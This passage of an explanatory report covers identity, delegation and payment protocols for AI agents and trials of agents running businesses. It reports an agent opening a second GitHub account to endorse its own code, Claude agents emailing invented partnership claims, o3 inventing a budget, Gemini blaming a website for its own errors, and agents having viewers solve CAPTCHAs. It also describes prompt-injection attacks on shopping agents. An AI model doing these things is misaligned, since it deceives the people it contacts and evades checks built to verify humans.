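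Visa's signature could help the designer by giving shops a reason to accept an agent's purchases even when they look suspicious. Lev Brodsky, chief technology officer of the payments company FinteqHub, gives the example of a purchase made at 3 a.m. from a cloud server by a visitor who shows no sign of being human. A fraud detector would probably flag it, though an agent might make such a purchase for ordinary reasons.

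The signature doesn't prove that the designer agreed to buy this font at this price. For that, the shop needs a mandate, a signed record of what she has authorised her agent to buy or pay.

### Credentials that carry limits

People already let software act for them within limits. When a user connects a calendar app to her email account, she approves a list of permissions and the app receives a token, so it never needs her password. Most systems that grant access this way use a standard called OAuth.

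Tobin South and colleagues, in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), propose extending this approach to agents. A service would receive three linked tokens:

- A user token identifies the principal. It comes from a company that already handles her logins.
- An agent token identifies the agent and can describe what it is and what it can do.
- A delegation token records that this principal has authorised this agent, with limits such as an expiry date.

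A designer might allow her agent to spend up to $200 on fonts until Friday. If it tried to order a $4,000 licence, the shop could refuse without working out whether the agent had misunderstood her or an attacker had taken control of it.

Someone still has to turn a user's instructions into limits that a computer can check. "Get whatever fonts the job needs" is clear enough for a human assistant, but it sets no price limit or end date. South and colleagues suggest using a language model to translate ordinary language into exact permissions for a person to review. The draft might leave out something the user cares about, and the user might approve it without reading it closely, as people often do with app permissions.

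In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues propose giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Anyone dealing with the instance could use the ID to look up information such as whether the underlying system has a safety certificate and whom to contact if it malfunctions. Chan and colleagues think IDs are most useful where an AI system can have a large effect, for example by making payments or contacting people.

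An ID for each instance might also make bans fairer. If each copy of Meta's Muse had its own ID, for example, Amazon could block one that misbehaved instead of all of them. However, the principal could start another copy in seconds, so the ban would achieve little unless the ID could also be traced to the principal.

Early products combine several of these ideas. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group, describes KYAPay, which puts a verified identity, permission to pay and spending limits into one token that an agent can show to any shop. KYAPay's developers have demonstrated a prototype with Visa. Another project, MCP-I, extends the Model Context Protocol to check an agent's permission when the agent acts and to produce a signed receipt.

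Governments are building digital identity too, but mainly for humans. By November 2027, European financial institutions must accept the EU's digital identity wallet for approving payments. The Decentralized Identity Foundation points out that the wallet assumes a person approves each transaction on her phone. She can't use it to let an agent spend €50 on groceries this week without asking her again. The group promotes open identity standards, so it has an interest in pointing out this gap, but an agent is clearly less useful if it needs its user's approval for every payment.

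### Proving that a human is involved

Some services don't need to identify the principal. A forum that wants to stop one person from running a thousand accounts only needs to verify that each account belongs to a different human.

*Personhood Credentials* (2024), by Steven Adler and colleagues, proposes a credential that lets people prove to a website that they are human without giving their name. An issuer, such as a government, confirms that someone is a real person and gives them a single credential. Each website receives a different pseudonym, so websites can't combine their records to track someone across the internet. The issuer can't see where people use their credentials either.

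The proposal assumes that an AI system can't enrol in person or break the cryptography. Better models wouldn't defeat it in the way they are defeating CAPTCHAs, because it doesn't rely on puzzles that are hard for AI. If GitHub had allowed only one account per credential, the Mythos 5 agent that opened a second account to endorse its own code would have needed credentials from two willing or deceived people.

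An agent can't get a personhood credential, but Adler and colleagues suggest that a person could use theirs to vouch for an agent. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, has built a version of this. A person visits a device called an Orb, which photographs their irises to check that they haven't enrolled before. World's AgentKit lets them link their agents' cryptocurrency wallets to their World ID. A website can then tell that a unique human is behind an agent without learning who. If it offered three free searches per person, someone running fifty copies of an agent would still get only three.

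Privacy is the main objection to World's approach, because nobody can replace their irises if the data leaks. World says it sends the pictures to the user's phone and stores the code derived from them only in encrypted fragments. In March 2024, Spain's data protection agency ordered World to suspend data collection, and two months later Hong Kong's privacy commissioner told it to stop scanning faces and irises. In January 2025, Brazil's regulator barred it from paying people for scans, because someone who needs the money may not consent freely.

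Personhood credentials could also exclude people. Someone who lives far from an Orb can't enrol easily, and people without government documents couldn't get a credential that is based on one. A person whom an issuer wrongly rejects could lose access to every website that requires its credential. Having several issuers would reduce this risk, but then one person might collect a credential from each, which would weaken the limit of one credential per person.

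An agent could also borrow or buy someone's credential. TechCrunch reported in May 2023 that buyers in China could get a verified World ID for as little as $30, based on scans of people in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. World has since added a check that compares the user's face with the picture taken at the Orb, which makes a purchased credential harder to use unless the seller is available to repeat the check. The check doesn't stop a person from openly linking a stranger's agent to their own World ID for a fee.

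Some RentAHuman posters offered a few dollars for passing an identity check. If people would vouch for an agent at that price, the credential wouldn't keep out an agent that wanted one account. It would still work against mass abuse, because an agent that wanted 10,000 accounts on one site would have to find 10,000 people to vouch for it.

### Know your agent in 2026

Banks and card networks call this kind of work "know your agent" (KYA), after "know your customer". It covers controls that identify an agent, its principal and the limits of its authority. At a conference in September, Zhuoqun Bian, the president of Ant Digital Technologies, asked, "Who's the agent? Who does it belong to? Who authorized it?" (Gordon, 2026, *‘Know your agent’*).

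Two days before Bian spoke, Ant International announced that it was working with Visa and Mastercard on a shared framework intended to let card networks, digital wallets and online marketplaces recognise the same trusted agents. Without it, one network might not recognise an agent that another has approved. The companies are working through BuildFin.ai, an industry group convened by Singapore's central bank. *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reports that Visa and Mastercard have also released products for managing the risks of agents. In August, PYMNTS's *Hong Kong Tests ‘Know Your Agent’ Controls in Payment Workflows* (2026) reported that Hong Kong was starting to test ways to identify agents acting for banks' customers.

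*Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) describes two pilots that had got further by November. In one, an agent pays invoices that a business has already approved. Billtrust, the supplier's payment company, uses Visa's protocol to recognise the agent, and BILL, the buyer's payment company, then completes the payment.

In the other pilot, an agent from the South Korean company Hyundai Card managed euros in a Frankfurt account and could request a currency exchange when the balance made one necessary. An agent at Kinexys, the blockchain unit of JPMorgan's payments business, verified the identity of Hyundai Card's agent and compared each request with a mandate signed by Hyundai Card. The Kinexys agent could then make the trade, refuse the request or pass it to a human.

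| Scheme | What has happened | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's signed requests | Four large web companies verify them automatically | In use |
| Google's signed requests | Some agents sign some requests | Experiment |
| Visa, BILL and Billtrust | Agents pay approved invoices | Live pilot |
| Kinexys and Hyundai Card | An agent manages euros under a signed mandate | First phase of a test finished |
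| Hong Kong's tests | Banks begin testing controls on payments | Early tests |
| Ant International, Visa and Mastercard | The companies agree to work on a shared framework | Announcement |

Both pilots involve established companies that have agreed in advance to deal with each other's software. Daly notes that the pilots are far from letting agents choose suppliers, negotiate terms and pay without help. The designer's agent would have to do all of that to run her business.

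The rules are also unsettled. In October, the banking trade body UK Finance asked for clearer rules on digital verification because agents raise new questions about authorisation, delegation, liability and trust (Liang, 2026, *UK Finance prepares for AI agents, wants clarity on digital verification*). Ten days later, *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) was planning a framework that would cover agents' identity and delegated authority.

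*The Mills Review*, an earlier FCA review of AI in retail finance, calls for one verifiable identity for the human who grants authority and another for the agent, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The UK doesn't currently define an agent's identity, and the review warns that competing private standards may not work together. It also says that full autonomy "seems unlikely to sit well with the current regulatory framework".

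### Agents that don't identify themselves

All these schemes depend on the agent, or whoever runs it, choosing to take part. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, Loosemore (2026) points out that an agent working in the customer's own browser may look just like the customer. The website receives the same cookies, account details and device signals. Bot detection may sometimes flag unusual behaviour, but it can't establish whether the customer authorised it.

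A website can't reasonably treat every unsigned request as suspicious, because people's browsers don't sign their requests either. Meunier and Major warn that a missing signature is no evidence that the visitor is a bot or has something to hide.

Developers may also have good reasons not to have their agents sign, as Amazon's dispute with Perplexity suggests. If signing mainly makes an agent easier to block, they will avoid it where they can. Websites could change that by letting signed agents skip CAPTCHAs and fraud checks, as Visa and Cloudflare intend for approved shopping agents.

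Loosemore advises services to protect important actions no matter who seems to be performing them. For example, before a large payment leaves the designer's account, her bank could ask her to confirm it on another device, then send her a receipt and give her time to cancel. This would work even if the bank never knew that an agent was involved, but it would also slow down customers who do everything themselves.

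An unsponsored agent has little to gain from most of these credentials. It has no cardholder for Visa to link it to and no principal to sign a delegation token. Web Bot Auth doesn't require a legal identity, so the agent could publish a public key at its own web address and sign its requests. Websites could then recognise it from one visit to the next, and it might slowly earn a good reputation. But a shop unfamiliar with the agent could tell only that the same unknown visitor had returned, and would have nobody to pursue if a payment went wrong.

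## Payment protocols built for AI agents

When a person clicks "buy" online, the shop treats the click as consent. If an agent clicks it, the agent's principal may never have seen the price. A signed request can show the shop which agent is visiting, but the shop and the principal's bank still need to know what the principal agreed to buy.

Several companies have designed payment protocols for agents, meaning shared rules for the messages that agents, shops and banks exchange. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, produces a detailed record of what the principal approved. Other protocols mainly limit what an agent can spend, and one of them, x402, lets an agent pay without naming a principal.

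### Buying headphones through AP2

Suppose the designer asks her agent to buy headphones for up to $120 by Friday without checking the final order with her. Google added support for this kind of purchase in April 2026, according to *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* (Nawrocki, 2026).

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, divides the work among five roles. One company can fill several of them.

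- The shopping agent finds the headphones and places the order.
- The trusted surface is a screen, perhaps in a wallet app, that shows the designer what she is approving. It has to run on ordinary code, not a language model.
- The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds her card details.
- The merchant is the shop.
- The merchant payment processor collects the money for the shop.

The designer authorises the purchase through two mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the agent shows it to the shop. The Payment Mandate covers what the agent may pay, and the agent shows it to the companies that handle the money. Each mandate starts out "open", as a set of limits. The agent later adds a "closed" version for one particular order. The purchase works like this:

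1. The agent tells the designer what it thinks she wants and drafts the two open mandates. The Checkout Mandate lists the headphones and shops she would accept. The Payment Mandate sets a maximum of $120, makes Friday the last day for payment and names her card. Both contain the agent's public key, so other software can't use them.
2. The trusted surface shows her the drafts. She approves them with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them with her private key. She can now get on with something else.
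3. On Wednesday the agent finds one of the listed pairs for $109. The shop sends it a signed checkout, which states the product and the price.
4. The agent writes the two closed mandates and signs them with its own private key. Both contain a hash of the shop's checkout, so nobody can change the order later without the change showing.
5. The agent sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the credential provider, which checks the signatures and confirms that the payment is within the designer's limits. It then returns a payment token for this purchase.
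6. The agent sends the token and both Checkout Mandates to the shop. The shop checks that the designer approved this shop and these headphones, and that the hash matches its latest version of the order.
7. The payment processor checks the Payment Mandates too, then takes the $109.
8. The payment processor and the shop each issue a signed receipt.

| Record | What it contains | Who signs it | Who checks it |
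|---|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout Mandate | Acceptable headphones and shops | The designer | The shop |
| Open Payment Mandate | Up to $120, by Friday, from her card | The designer | Credential provider, payment processor and sometimes the card network |
| Closed Checkout Mandate | One pair from one shop | The agent | The shop |
| Closed Payment Mandate | $109 to that shop | The agent | Credential provider, payment processor and sometimes the card network |
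| Payment Receipt | Whether the payment succeeded | The payment processor | Anyone settling a dispute |
| Checkout Receipt | Whether the shop accepted the order | The shop | Anyone settling a dispute |

If the designer would rather approve the order herself, she signs the closed mandates directly after the agent has filled the basket. A shop can also require her approval. For example, if it can't tell whether an order meets her limits, it can return an error that brings her back to confirm.

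If the designer has no digital credential to sign with, the company that provides her agent can sign for her after getting her consent, but the shop then has to trust that company. Shops would probably trust a large provider such as Google. Someone who built an agent for their own errands might have to use a credential from a bank or wallet instead.

### What a mandate can and can't express

AP2's *Checkout Mandate* can limit what an agent may buy in only two ways, by listing shops and by listing products by their IDs. The designer can't write "comfortable headphones with good reviews" into the mandate. Her agent has to choose candidates before she signs, and if a better pair goes on sale on Thursday, it must ask her again, while a human assistant with the same instructions could buy that pair without asking.

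Developers can invent other kinds of limit. But a shop must treat any limit it doesn't recognise in a mandate as unmet, so a new kind is useful only once shops support it.

The limits on money are more flexible. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lets the designer restrict which shops her agent pays, which cards it uses, and how often it pays. For an agent that renews her software subscriptions, for example, she could allow one payment a month for a year, with a total budget of $1,000.

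The specification is still inconsistent about how to write prices. It defines the maximum price as a whole number of cents, so $120 is 12000, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50. A program that read 12000 as dollars would let the agent spend a hundred times what the designer intended.

AP2 also keeps some information from the shop. The $120 limit is in the Payment Mandate, which the shop doesn't need to read, so a shop charging $109 needn't find out that the buyer would have paid more. This privacy is weaker if the shop processes its own payments, because the processor has to check the limit.

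### How the record helps in a dispute

If the designer tells her bank that she never agreed to the $109 charge, whoever handles the dispute under AP2 gathers both pairs of mandates and both receipts. They recalculate the hash of the shop's checkout and confirm that the two closed mandates refer to that order. They also repeat the checks on signatures and limits, and confirm that each receipt belongs to the right mandate. If everything matches, they have good evidence of what she approved and what the shop offered.

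That evidence doesn't determine who pays. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* leaves that decision to the card network or other payment system operator. The specification also sets no rules for how long companies must keep the records or how an investigator should obtain them.

The mandates would make some disputes easy to settle. If the shop sent the wrong headphones, its own signed checkout would show that it broke its promise. If the agent paid $180, a company would have failed in its duty to check the limit, and the designer would have a strong argument that this company should pay.

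A misunderstanding would be harder to sort out. Say she asked for wired headphones, the agent listed a wireless pair by mistake, and she approved the list without noticing. The records would show that she agreed to buy wireless headphones, but they don't have to include the conversation in which she asked for wired ones. She would probably have to rely on the shop's returns policy.

Mandates could leave some buyers worse off than they are now. US law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50, but a signed mandate makes it harder to argue that a charge was unauthorised.

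### If an attacker controls the agent

A shopping agent has to read web pages written by strangers. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in such a page and the agent follows them as if they came from its principal. AP2 is built on the assumption that nobody can currently prevent such attacks, so it treats every AI agent as a potential attacker and is designed to limit the damage an agent can do.

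The attacker who tricked the agent AIxbt into sending $100,000 worth of ether faced no such limit. If an attacker took over the designer's agent after she signed her mandates, the companies that check the mandates should refuse any payment over $120. The shop should also refuse to sell anything she hadn't listed, so at worst she would end up with an overpriced or mediocre pair of headphones.

This protection depends on the mandate being sound. The agent drafts it, so an attacker who reaches the agent early could get it to add a dishonest shop or raise the limit to $1,200. The trusted surface would show the designer these changes accurately, but she would have to notice them. The shop's signature wouldn't help, because it proves only that the shop made the offer, and a fraudulent shop can sign an offer too.

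An attacker could also try to use one mandate several times. If the designer's mandate lists ten shops, the agent could order a $109 pair from each. Each order would be within her limit, but together they would cost $1,090. Under the specification, an agent may reuse a mandate only if the first attempt was rejected, but an agent under an attacker's control might ignore that rule.

The AP2 documentation suggests having ordinary code hold the agent's private key and check each closed mandate before signing it. That code could refuse to sign a second order. Credential providers and card networks may also reject overlapping orders, but AP2 doesn't require them to. The designer's losses are therefore limited to $120 only if somebody has built one of these safeguards properly.

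An attack's chance of success would also depend on the model and the software around it, neither of which AP2 specifies. The protocol can make a stolen mandate hard to use elsewhere, but it can't stop an agent from making a bad choice that the mandate allows.

### Google hands AP2 to the FIDO Alliance

The FIDO Alliance is an industry group best known for passkeys, which replace passwords. On 28 April 2026, it announced that Google had donated AP2 to the group, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*. Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, a framework it developed with Google for recording what a user has authorised.

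The FIDO Alliance says members from Mastercard and Visa chair the working group on payments, and members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair another on how agents prove their authority. One of the second group's vice-chairs is from Amazon, even though Amazon blocks Meta's Muse from its store. Amazon complained partly that Muse didn't identify itself, so the company may see a common standard as a way to admit agents on its own terms.

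AP2 isn't yet an official FIDO standard. The FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes the contributions from Google and Mastercard as a foundation that members will evaluate and develop further. Nawrocki points out that the donation also keeps Google closely involved in a market it wants to be part of.

It is hard to tell how many real purchases use AP2. Shops can adopt it through the Universal Commerce Protocol, a set of rules for taking orders from AI assistants. When a shop and an assistant both switch on the feature, the protocol's *AP2 Mandates Extension* (2026) requires the shop to sign its prices and the assistant to supply the mandates. But the sample agents that come with AP2 use imitation payment companies and move no real money, and the documentation describes fully delegated purchases as a near-future use.

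### OpenAI, Stripe and checkout inside ChatGPT

OpenAI and Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) in September 2025. They designed it for someone who finds a product while talking to an AI assistant and wants to buy it there.

Under ACP, the shop tells the assistant the price and delivery options, and the buyer confirms the order in the chat. A payment company then issues a token in place of the buyer's card number. The token works only at that shop, up to a set amount and for a limited time. The shop charges the token through its own payment system and remains the seller.

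An attacker who stole the token couldn't spend it at another shop. But the token doesn't describe the headphones or record what the buyer asked for. In a dispute, the buyer and the shop would probably have to rely on order records from the shop and the assistant's developer.

OpenAI first used ACP in Instant Checkout, which let people in the US buy from Etsy sellers without leaving ChatGPT. OpenAI planned to add shops that use Shopify, an online store service, but only about 12 of Shopify's millions of merchants went live, according to The Keyword. On 24 March 2026, OpenAI said the first version of Instant Checkout hadn't been flexible enough and that OpenAI would let shops use their own checkouts, TechInformed's *OpenAI refocuses ChatGPT shopping on discovery* reported.

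OpenAI then concentrated on helping people find products. Shops can still build apps that run inside ChatGPT and could take payments, but most shops with such apps seem to send customers to their own websites to pay, according to Forrester's *Agentic Payments in B2C Commerce*. Shops may have no reason to accept purchases through a protocol, even if it makes them technically possible.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (13 November 2026) describes a wallet, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, that lets agents pay without seeing the user's card number. Shops can accept these payments with their existing systems, but need to make sure their bot detection and fraud checks don't block the agent. Buyers keep their card's rewards and its protection in eligible disputes.

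*OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the wallet requires a Face ID check for every purchase, in which the user's phone recognises her face. An agent using the wallet therefore can't buy the designer's headphones on Wednesday unless she is there to approve the purchase. If it needed to make 200 small purchases, she would have to show her face 200 times.

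The check makes the wallet safer than a card number stored in the agent's memory, because an attacker who takes over the agent still has to get the owner to approve the payment, and she might notice the wrong shop or price. OpenAI has given up much of the convenience of a delegated purchase for that protection, at least at first.

So far, few people can use ChatGPT's wallet, which works through OpenAI's "dots" agents. It is open at first only to a limited number of US Pro subscribers who are at least 18 and have a US-issued card, according to Slashdot's *ChatGPT's New Wallet Lets AI Agents Shop For You* (2026). By comparison, Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users and nearly 100 million paying ones.

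### Mastercard Agent Pay

Mastercard announced Agent Pay in April 2025. Like ACP and ChatGPT Wallet, it replaces the card number with a token, as phones already do for contactless payments. Each Agent Pay token belongs to one registered agent acting for one cardholder, so the cardholder's bank can tell that an agent is making the purchase and apply any limits the cardholder has set.

Suppose the designer uses two agents, one for shopping and one for her business. Each can have its own token for the same card. If the shopping agent misbehaves, she or her bank can cancel its token without replacing the card or stopping the business agent.

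Agent Pay builds on Mastercard's existing network rules, including those for refunds and disputes, so a shop that already takes Mastercard doesn't need a new way to get paid. Mastercard designed Verifiable Intent to work with AP2, so a future Agent Pay purchase might carry both a token that limits the payment and a signed record of what the cardholder wanted.

### How x402 works

Coinbase launched the x402 payment protocol in May 2025. It is named after 402, the code a web server can return to mean "payment required". The code has been part of the web's rules since the 1990s, but hardly anyone used it because the web had no standard way to pay.

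Suppose an agent wants to look up a company's address in a database that charges two cents per search. With x402, the purchase works like this:

1. The agent sends its search to the database's server.
2. The server returns code 402 with the price, the address of its cryptocurrency wallet and the tokens it accepts.
3. The agent signs an authorisation to pay two cents from its own wallet and sends the search again with the authorisation attached.
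4. A company called a facilitator checks the signature and submits the payment to the blockchain. It also covers the network's fee, so the agent needs only the stablecoin.
5. The server returns the address.

The agent needs only a wallet with money in it. It doesn't open an account or give a name, and nobody has to approve the payment.

The seller takes little risk because it can wait for payment before it answers, but a dishonest server could keep the agent's two cents and send nothing back, and no card company would refund it. That loss hardly matters for a two-cent search, and the agent can use a different database next time. Paying $109 for headphones this way would be much riskier.

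x402 also suits agents that do have principals, because card payments are too expensive for very small purchases. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) points out that the fee on a three-cent card payment could exceed the payment itself, while a stablecoin payment on Coinbase's Base network costs less than a cent. It reports figures from the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis, which found that 87% of x402 payments on Base were for ten cents or less.

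The largest category of purchases was access to AI models, which an agent can buy one request at a time. An agent could therefore use x402 to pay for the model it runs on as well as its searches.

### How much of x402's volume is real

The largest figures for x402 are misleading. In *Half of x402’s Transaction Volume Is Artificial*, Vaughn (2026) gives the protocol's reported 30-day total as 75.41 million transactions worth $24 million. About half of that activity was wash trading, in which people trade with themselves to make a market look busy. Vaughn puts the real volume at about $28,000 a day, or roughly $840,000 over 30 days, which is 3.5% of the reported value.

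Other counts are also far below $24 million. CryptoRank's *Analysts temper hype on x402, agentic AI commerce growth* compares the 30-day figure on x402's own website with estimates from two data companies. Allium counted about $3 million and Artemis less than $2 million. Artemis classed 48% of transactions as artificial, and these made up 81% of the total value, so the artificial payments were larger on average than the real ones.

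The artificial share also changes a lot over time. According to Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon*, Artemis classed an average of 64% of transactions as artificial between November 2025 and February 2026, with a one-day peak of 90%. Four Pillars separately reported a fall from about 90% early on to the 20s. Artemis keeps its exact method secret to stop people designing fake trades that evade it, which also makes the figures hard for outsiders to check.

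The most careful estimate is in *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain investigation company TRM Labs. Hodge counted 198.9 million x402 payments on three blockchains since May 2025, worth $52.7 million in total, or about 26 cents each on average. If $24 million really had changed hands in 30 days, that month would account for nearly half of the total Hodge found in well over a year.

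Hodge then removed payments that people made to themselves, bulk payments from one or two sources, and sellers with fewer than ten different buyers. This left $25.62 million. Some of the removed payments may have been genuine, since a new seller could easily have fewer than ten buyers.

Even a genuine x402 payment may not come from an AI agent, because an ordinary program can follow the same steps and leaves the same trace on the blockchain. Hodge used two tests to estimate how much of the $25.62 million came from agents:

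| Test | What counted as an agent | Share | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | A payer whose payments averaged under $1 and varied in size | 7.5% | $1.9 million |
| Strict | The same, but active over several months and either listed in a public register of agents or paying more than one seller | 0.6% | $150,000 |

Both tests assume that an agent tries different services and so pays different prices. As Hodge acknowledges, the tests could miss agents that do one job and buy from one supplier. They could also count a simple program as an agent if its supplier varies its prices. Hodge estimates that agents currently spend about $5,000 to $11,000 a month, roughly what a few freelancers earn.

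TRM Labs sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, so it benefits if businesses think these payments need more monitoring, but that gives it no obvious reason to understate agents' spending.

None of these figures measures how many agents have no principal. Some owners list their agents in a public register, but most don't, and nobody verifies the entries. Banks' controls for spotting unusual payments may not help much either. Hodge points out that x402 payments are too small for limits based on value and too numerous for limits based on how often a person pays.

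### Bank accounts and cards for agents

A principal can also give her agent an ordinary account or card. This requires no new protocol, and the agent can pay any business that takes cards, as long as the business's website doesn't block the agent.

Meow's service opens a business account at an agent's request, but the bank must still identify the same people. If the designer's agent uses it to open an account for her business, she has to pass the identity check. The agent can save her time by filling in the forms and collecting the documents, but it has to put her name on them. An unsponsored agent could make the same request but would have nobody to name for the identity check.

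Once the account is open, she may never have to repeat the check for her agents. A business can usually issue several cards from one account, each with its own limit. If she runs fifty copies of her agent, she could give each a card with a limit of $50 a month, so she could lose at most $2,500 a month. A problem with one card wouldn't stop the other 49 copies from working.

This gives her less protection than a mandate, because a card limit restricts how much an agent spends but not what it buys. An attacker who took over one copy could spend its whole $50 on anything. The agent might also type the card number into a fake shop, which can't happen with ChatGPT Wallet because the agent never sees the number.

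### Who stands behind each payment

| Way to pay | Whose identity stands behind the payment | Who bears the loss | Could an unsponsored agent use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 with a card | The person who approved the mandate | Depends on the card network's rules, with the mandates as evidence | No; it has no user to approve the mandate |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | The buyer whose card the token replaces | Depends on the usual card rules; the shop remains the seller | No; it has no card |
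| ChatGPT Wallet | The ChatGPT subscriber | Depends on the usual card rules, in eligible disputes | No; it has no subscription, card or face |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | The cardholder, with a registered agent | Depends on the usual card rules | No; it has no card |
| Business account or card | The company and the people its bank identified | Usually the company, up to the limit it set | No; it has no human to name |
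| x402 | Perhaps nobody; the seller sees only a wallet address | The payer, if the seller doesn't deliver | Yes, if it has stablecoins |

AP2 can also carry x402 payments. This wouldn't help an unsponsored agent much, because a shop that asks for a mandate wants proof that a user approved the purchase. The agent could create a key and sign a mandate as its own user, but the shop would have no reason to trust the signature.

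That leaves the agent with whatever businesses sell through x402 alone. It could buy data, searches and access to AI models, and sell its own services the same way. An agent that charges three cents to check a fact and spends one cent on each search could in principle cover its costs without giving a name. It would struggle to buy the headphones, since most shops that sell physical goods expect a card.

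The agent's income would also depend on one company. Hodge found that 99.6% of the value paid through x402 was in USDC, a stablecoin from the US company Circle. If Circle froze the agent's address, the agent could create a new wallet within seconds and start earning again, but it would lose its savings.

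## Trials in which agents met several checks at once

An agent selling T-shirts online has to get an email address, register with a printing company, solve any CAPTCHA it meets, provide an account for its earnings and keep a profile on a social network that suspends bots. If it had an independent 80% chance of passing each of these five checks, its chance of passing all five at the first attempt would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Testing one check at a time can therefore overstate an agent's ability to run a business.

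Work benchmarks usually leave these checks out. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in 2025, gives an agent the brief and files from a freelance project, and people compare its work with what a professional delivered. The agent doesn't have to win the client, sign anything or get paid. A high score shows that it can do a freelancer's work once someone else has secured the job.

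Vending-Bench, a simulation from the start-up Andon Labs, covers more of a business, because the agent has to find suppliers and set prices for a vending machine. But the suppliers are simulated too, and they don't ask for identity documents. This is reasonable in a test of ability, since an agent that fails a CAPTCHA may still be good at setting prices. Finding out how far an agent gets with the checks in place requires testing it on real websites.

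### The AI Village

The charity AI Digest has run a project called the AI Village since April 2025. Several agents, each with its own computer and internet access, work towards a goal for a few hours every weekday while the public watches.

According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, AI Digest gives each agent a Google account to start with, which many websites accept in place of a new registration. Agents have used these accounts to join Substack, Twitter and Printful, a company that prints and ships goods to order.

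The first goal was to raise money for charity. Seven models worked on it over 38 days, usually four at a time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most effective, set up a donation page and a Twitter account. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* reports that the agents raised $1,481 for one charity and $503 for another. Reddit suspended OpenAI's o1 as a bot while o1 was still earning the reputation it needed to post freely, and the Claude agents refused to tick boxes that read "I am not a robot". By the last day the team could no longer use either of its Twitter accounts, according to AI Digest's *Collaboratively choose a charity and raise as much money as you can*.

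Next, the agents tried to write a story and gather 100 people to celebrate it. They opened accounts on some sites, but others required a phone number or an identity document, and most of the agents couldn't solve reCAPTCHA's picture grids. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* adds that o3's invitation on the events site Partiful stopped at a code sent by text message. Viewers could talk to the agents in a group chat at the time, and some coached them through CAPTCHAs.

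Finding a venue was harder. One quoted $7,500, which the agents didn't have, though o3 had made up a budget. Others required permits or nonprofit status, according to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*. After weeks of this, a staff member told the agents to choose a public park and not to get a permit. On 18 June 2025, 23 people came to Dolores Park in San Francisco, where a volunteer read the story aloud.

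Later that month, four agents began competing to run the most profitable merchandise store. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the four, wrote in *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected* that AI Digest gave them a staff member's details for any step that required a human. Two Claude agents asked viewers to solve CAPTCHAs for them, and the viewers did. AI Digest's *Create your own merch store* reports that o3 got stuck on a CAPTCHA that required finding a toy aeroplane.

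Partway through the contest, AI Digest closed the chat to the public to see how the agents would manage alone. After about three weeks, the four stores had made a combined profit of $255, and Claude Opus 4 had earned nearly half of it.

After the agents registered, their own mistakes caused much of the trouble. Claude Opus 4 spent more than 75 minutes trying to create its store before a viewer told it the name was too long. Gemini 2.5 Pro misclicked for most of two weeks and attributed the resulting problems to the website.

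In September 2025, agents designed an experiment that needed 126 participants, but CAPTCHAs and website errors got in the way of recruiting and they found only 39, according to AI Digest. They then discovered that they had forgotten to build the different conditions the experiment was supposed to compare.

### The same goals a year later

AI Digest repeated the fundraiser in spring 2026 with stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and gave them a similar number of hours. The agents produced several websites, a promotional video and a quiz, but raised $510, about a quarter of the 2025 total.

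Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes the drop in donations mainly to a smaller audience. Viewers had been the main donors in 2025, and a year later they could no longer join the chat and help. A fundraiser run by AI was also less of a novelty, and the agents aimed most of their promotion at other agents. As with Truth Terminal, some of the early money seems to have come from people's curiosity about AI.

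AI Digest also introduced a check of its own, which requires agents to request approval before they contact strangers. It did so after discovering in late 2025 that Claude agents had tried to send about 300 emails to charities and others, most of them containing invented claims about partnerships or the popularity of a game. AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase* reports that approvals were slow during the 2026 fundraiser, and that a human verified Gemini's account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, by posting on X.

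In June 2026 AI Digest asked the agents to organise another event. This time it assigned them Larissa Schiavo, an experienced organiser, who offered them two venues and signed the rental agreement for the one they chose. According to AI Digest's *Village Echoes*, the agents coordinated much better than the 2025 group, caught a wrong street address before it reached the flyers and built apps for the guests. They had the venue within a day and held the event within a week. More than 70 people said they would come, and 15 attended.

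The venue was the biggest obstacle in 2025. In 2026 a person found a venue and signed for it, so the two events don't show whether the newer models could have rented a room.

### Project Vend

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet, according to Anthropic. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and tried to avoid bankruptcy. The Decoder reported that it lost money in its first month, partly because it sold items below cost and gave discounts.

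A second phase used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, with better tools and instructions. The business opened machines in New York and London and largely stopped having weeks in which it lost money, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). One of the most useful changes was making Claudius look up prices and delivery times before answering customers.

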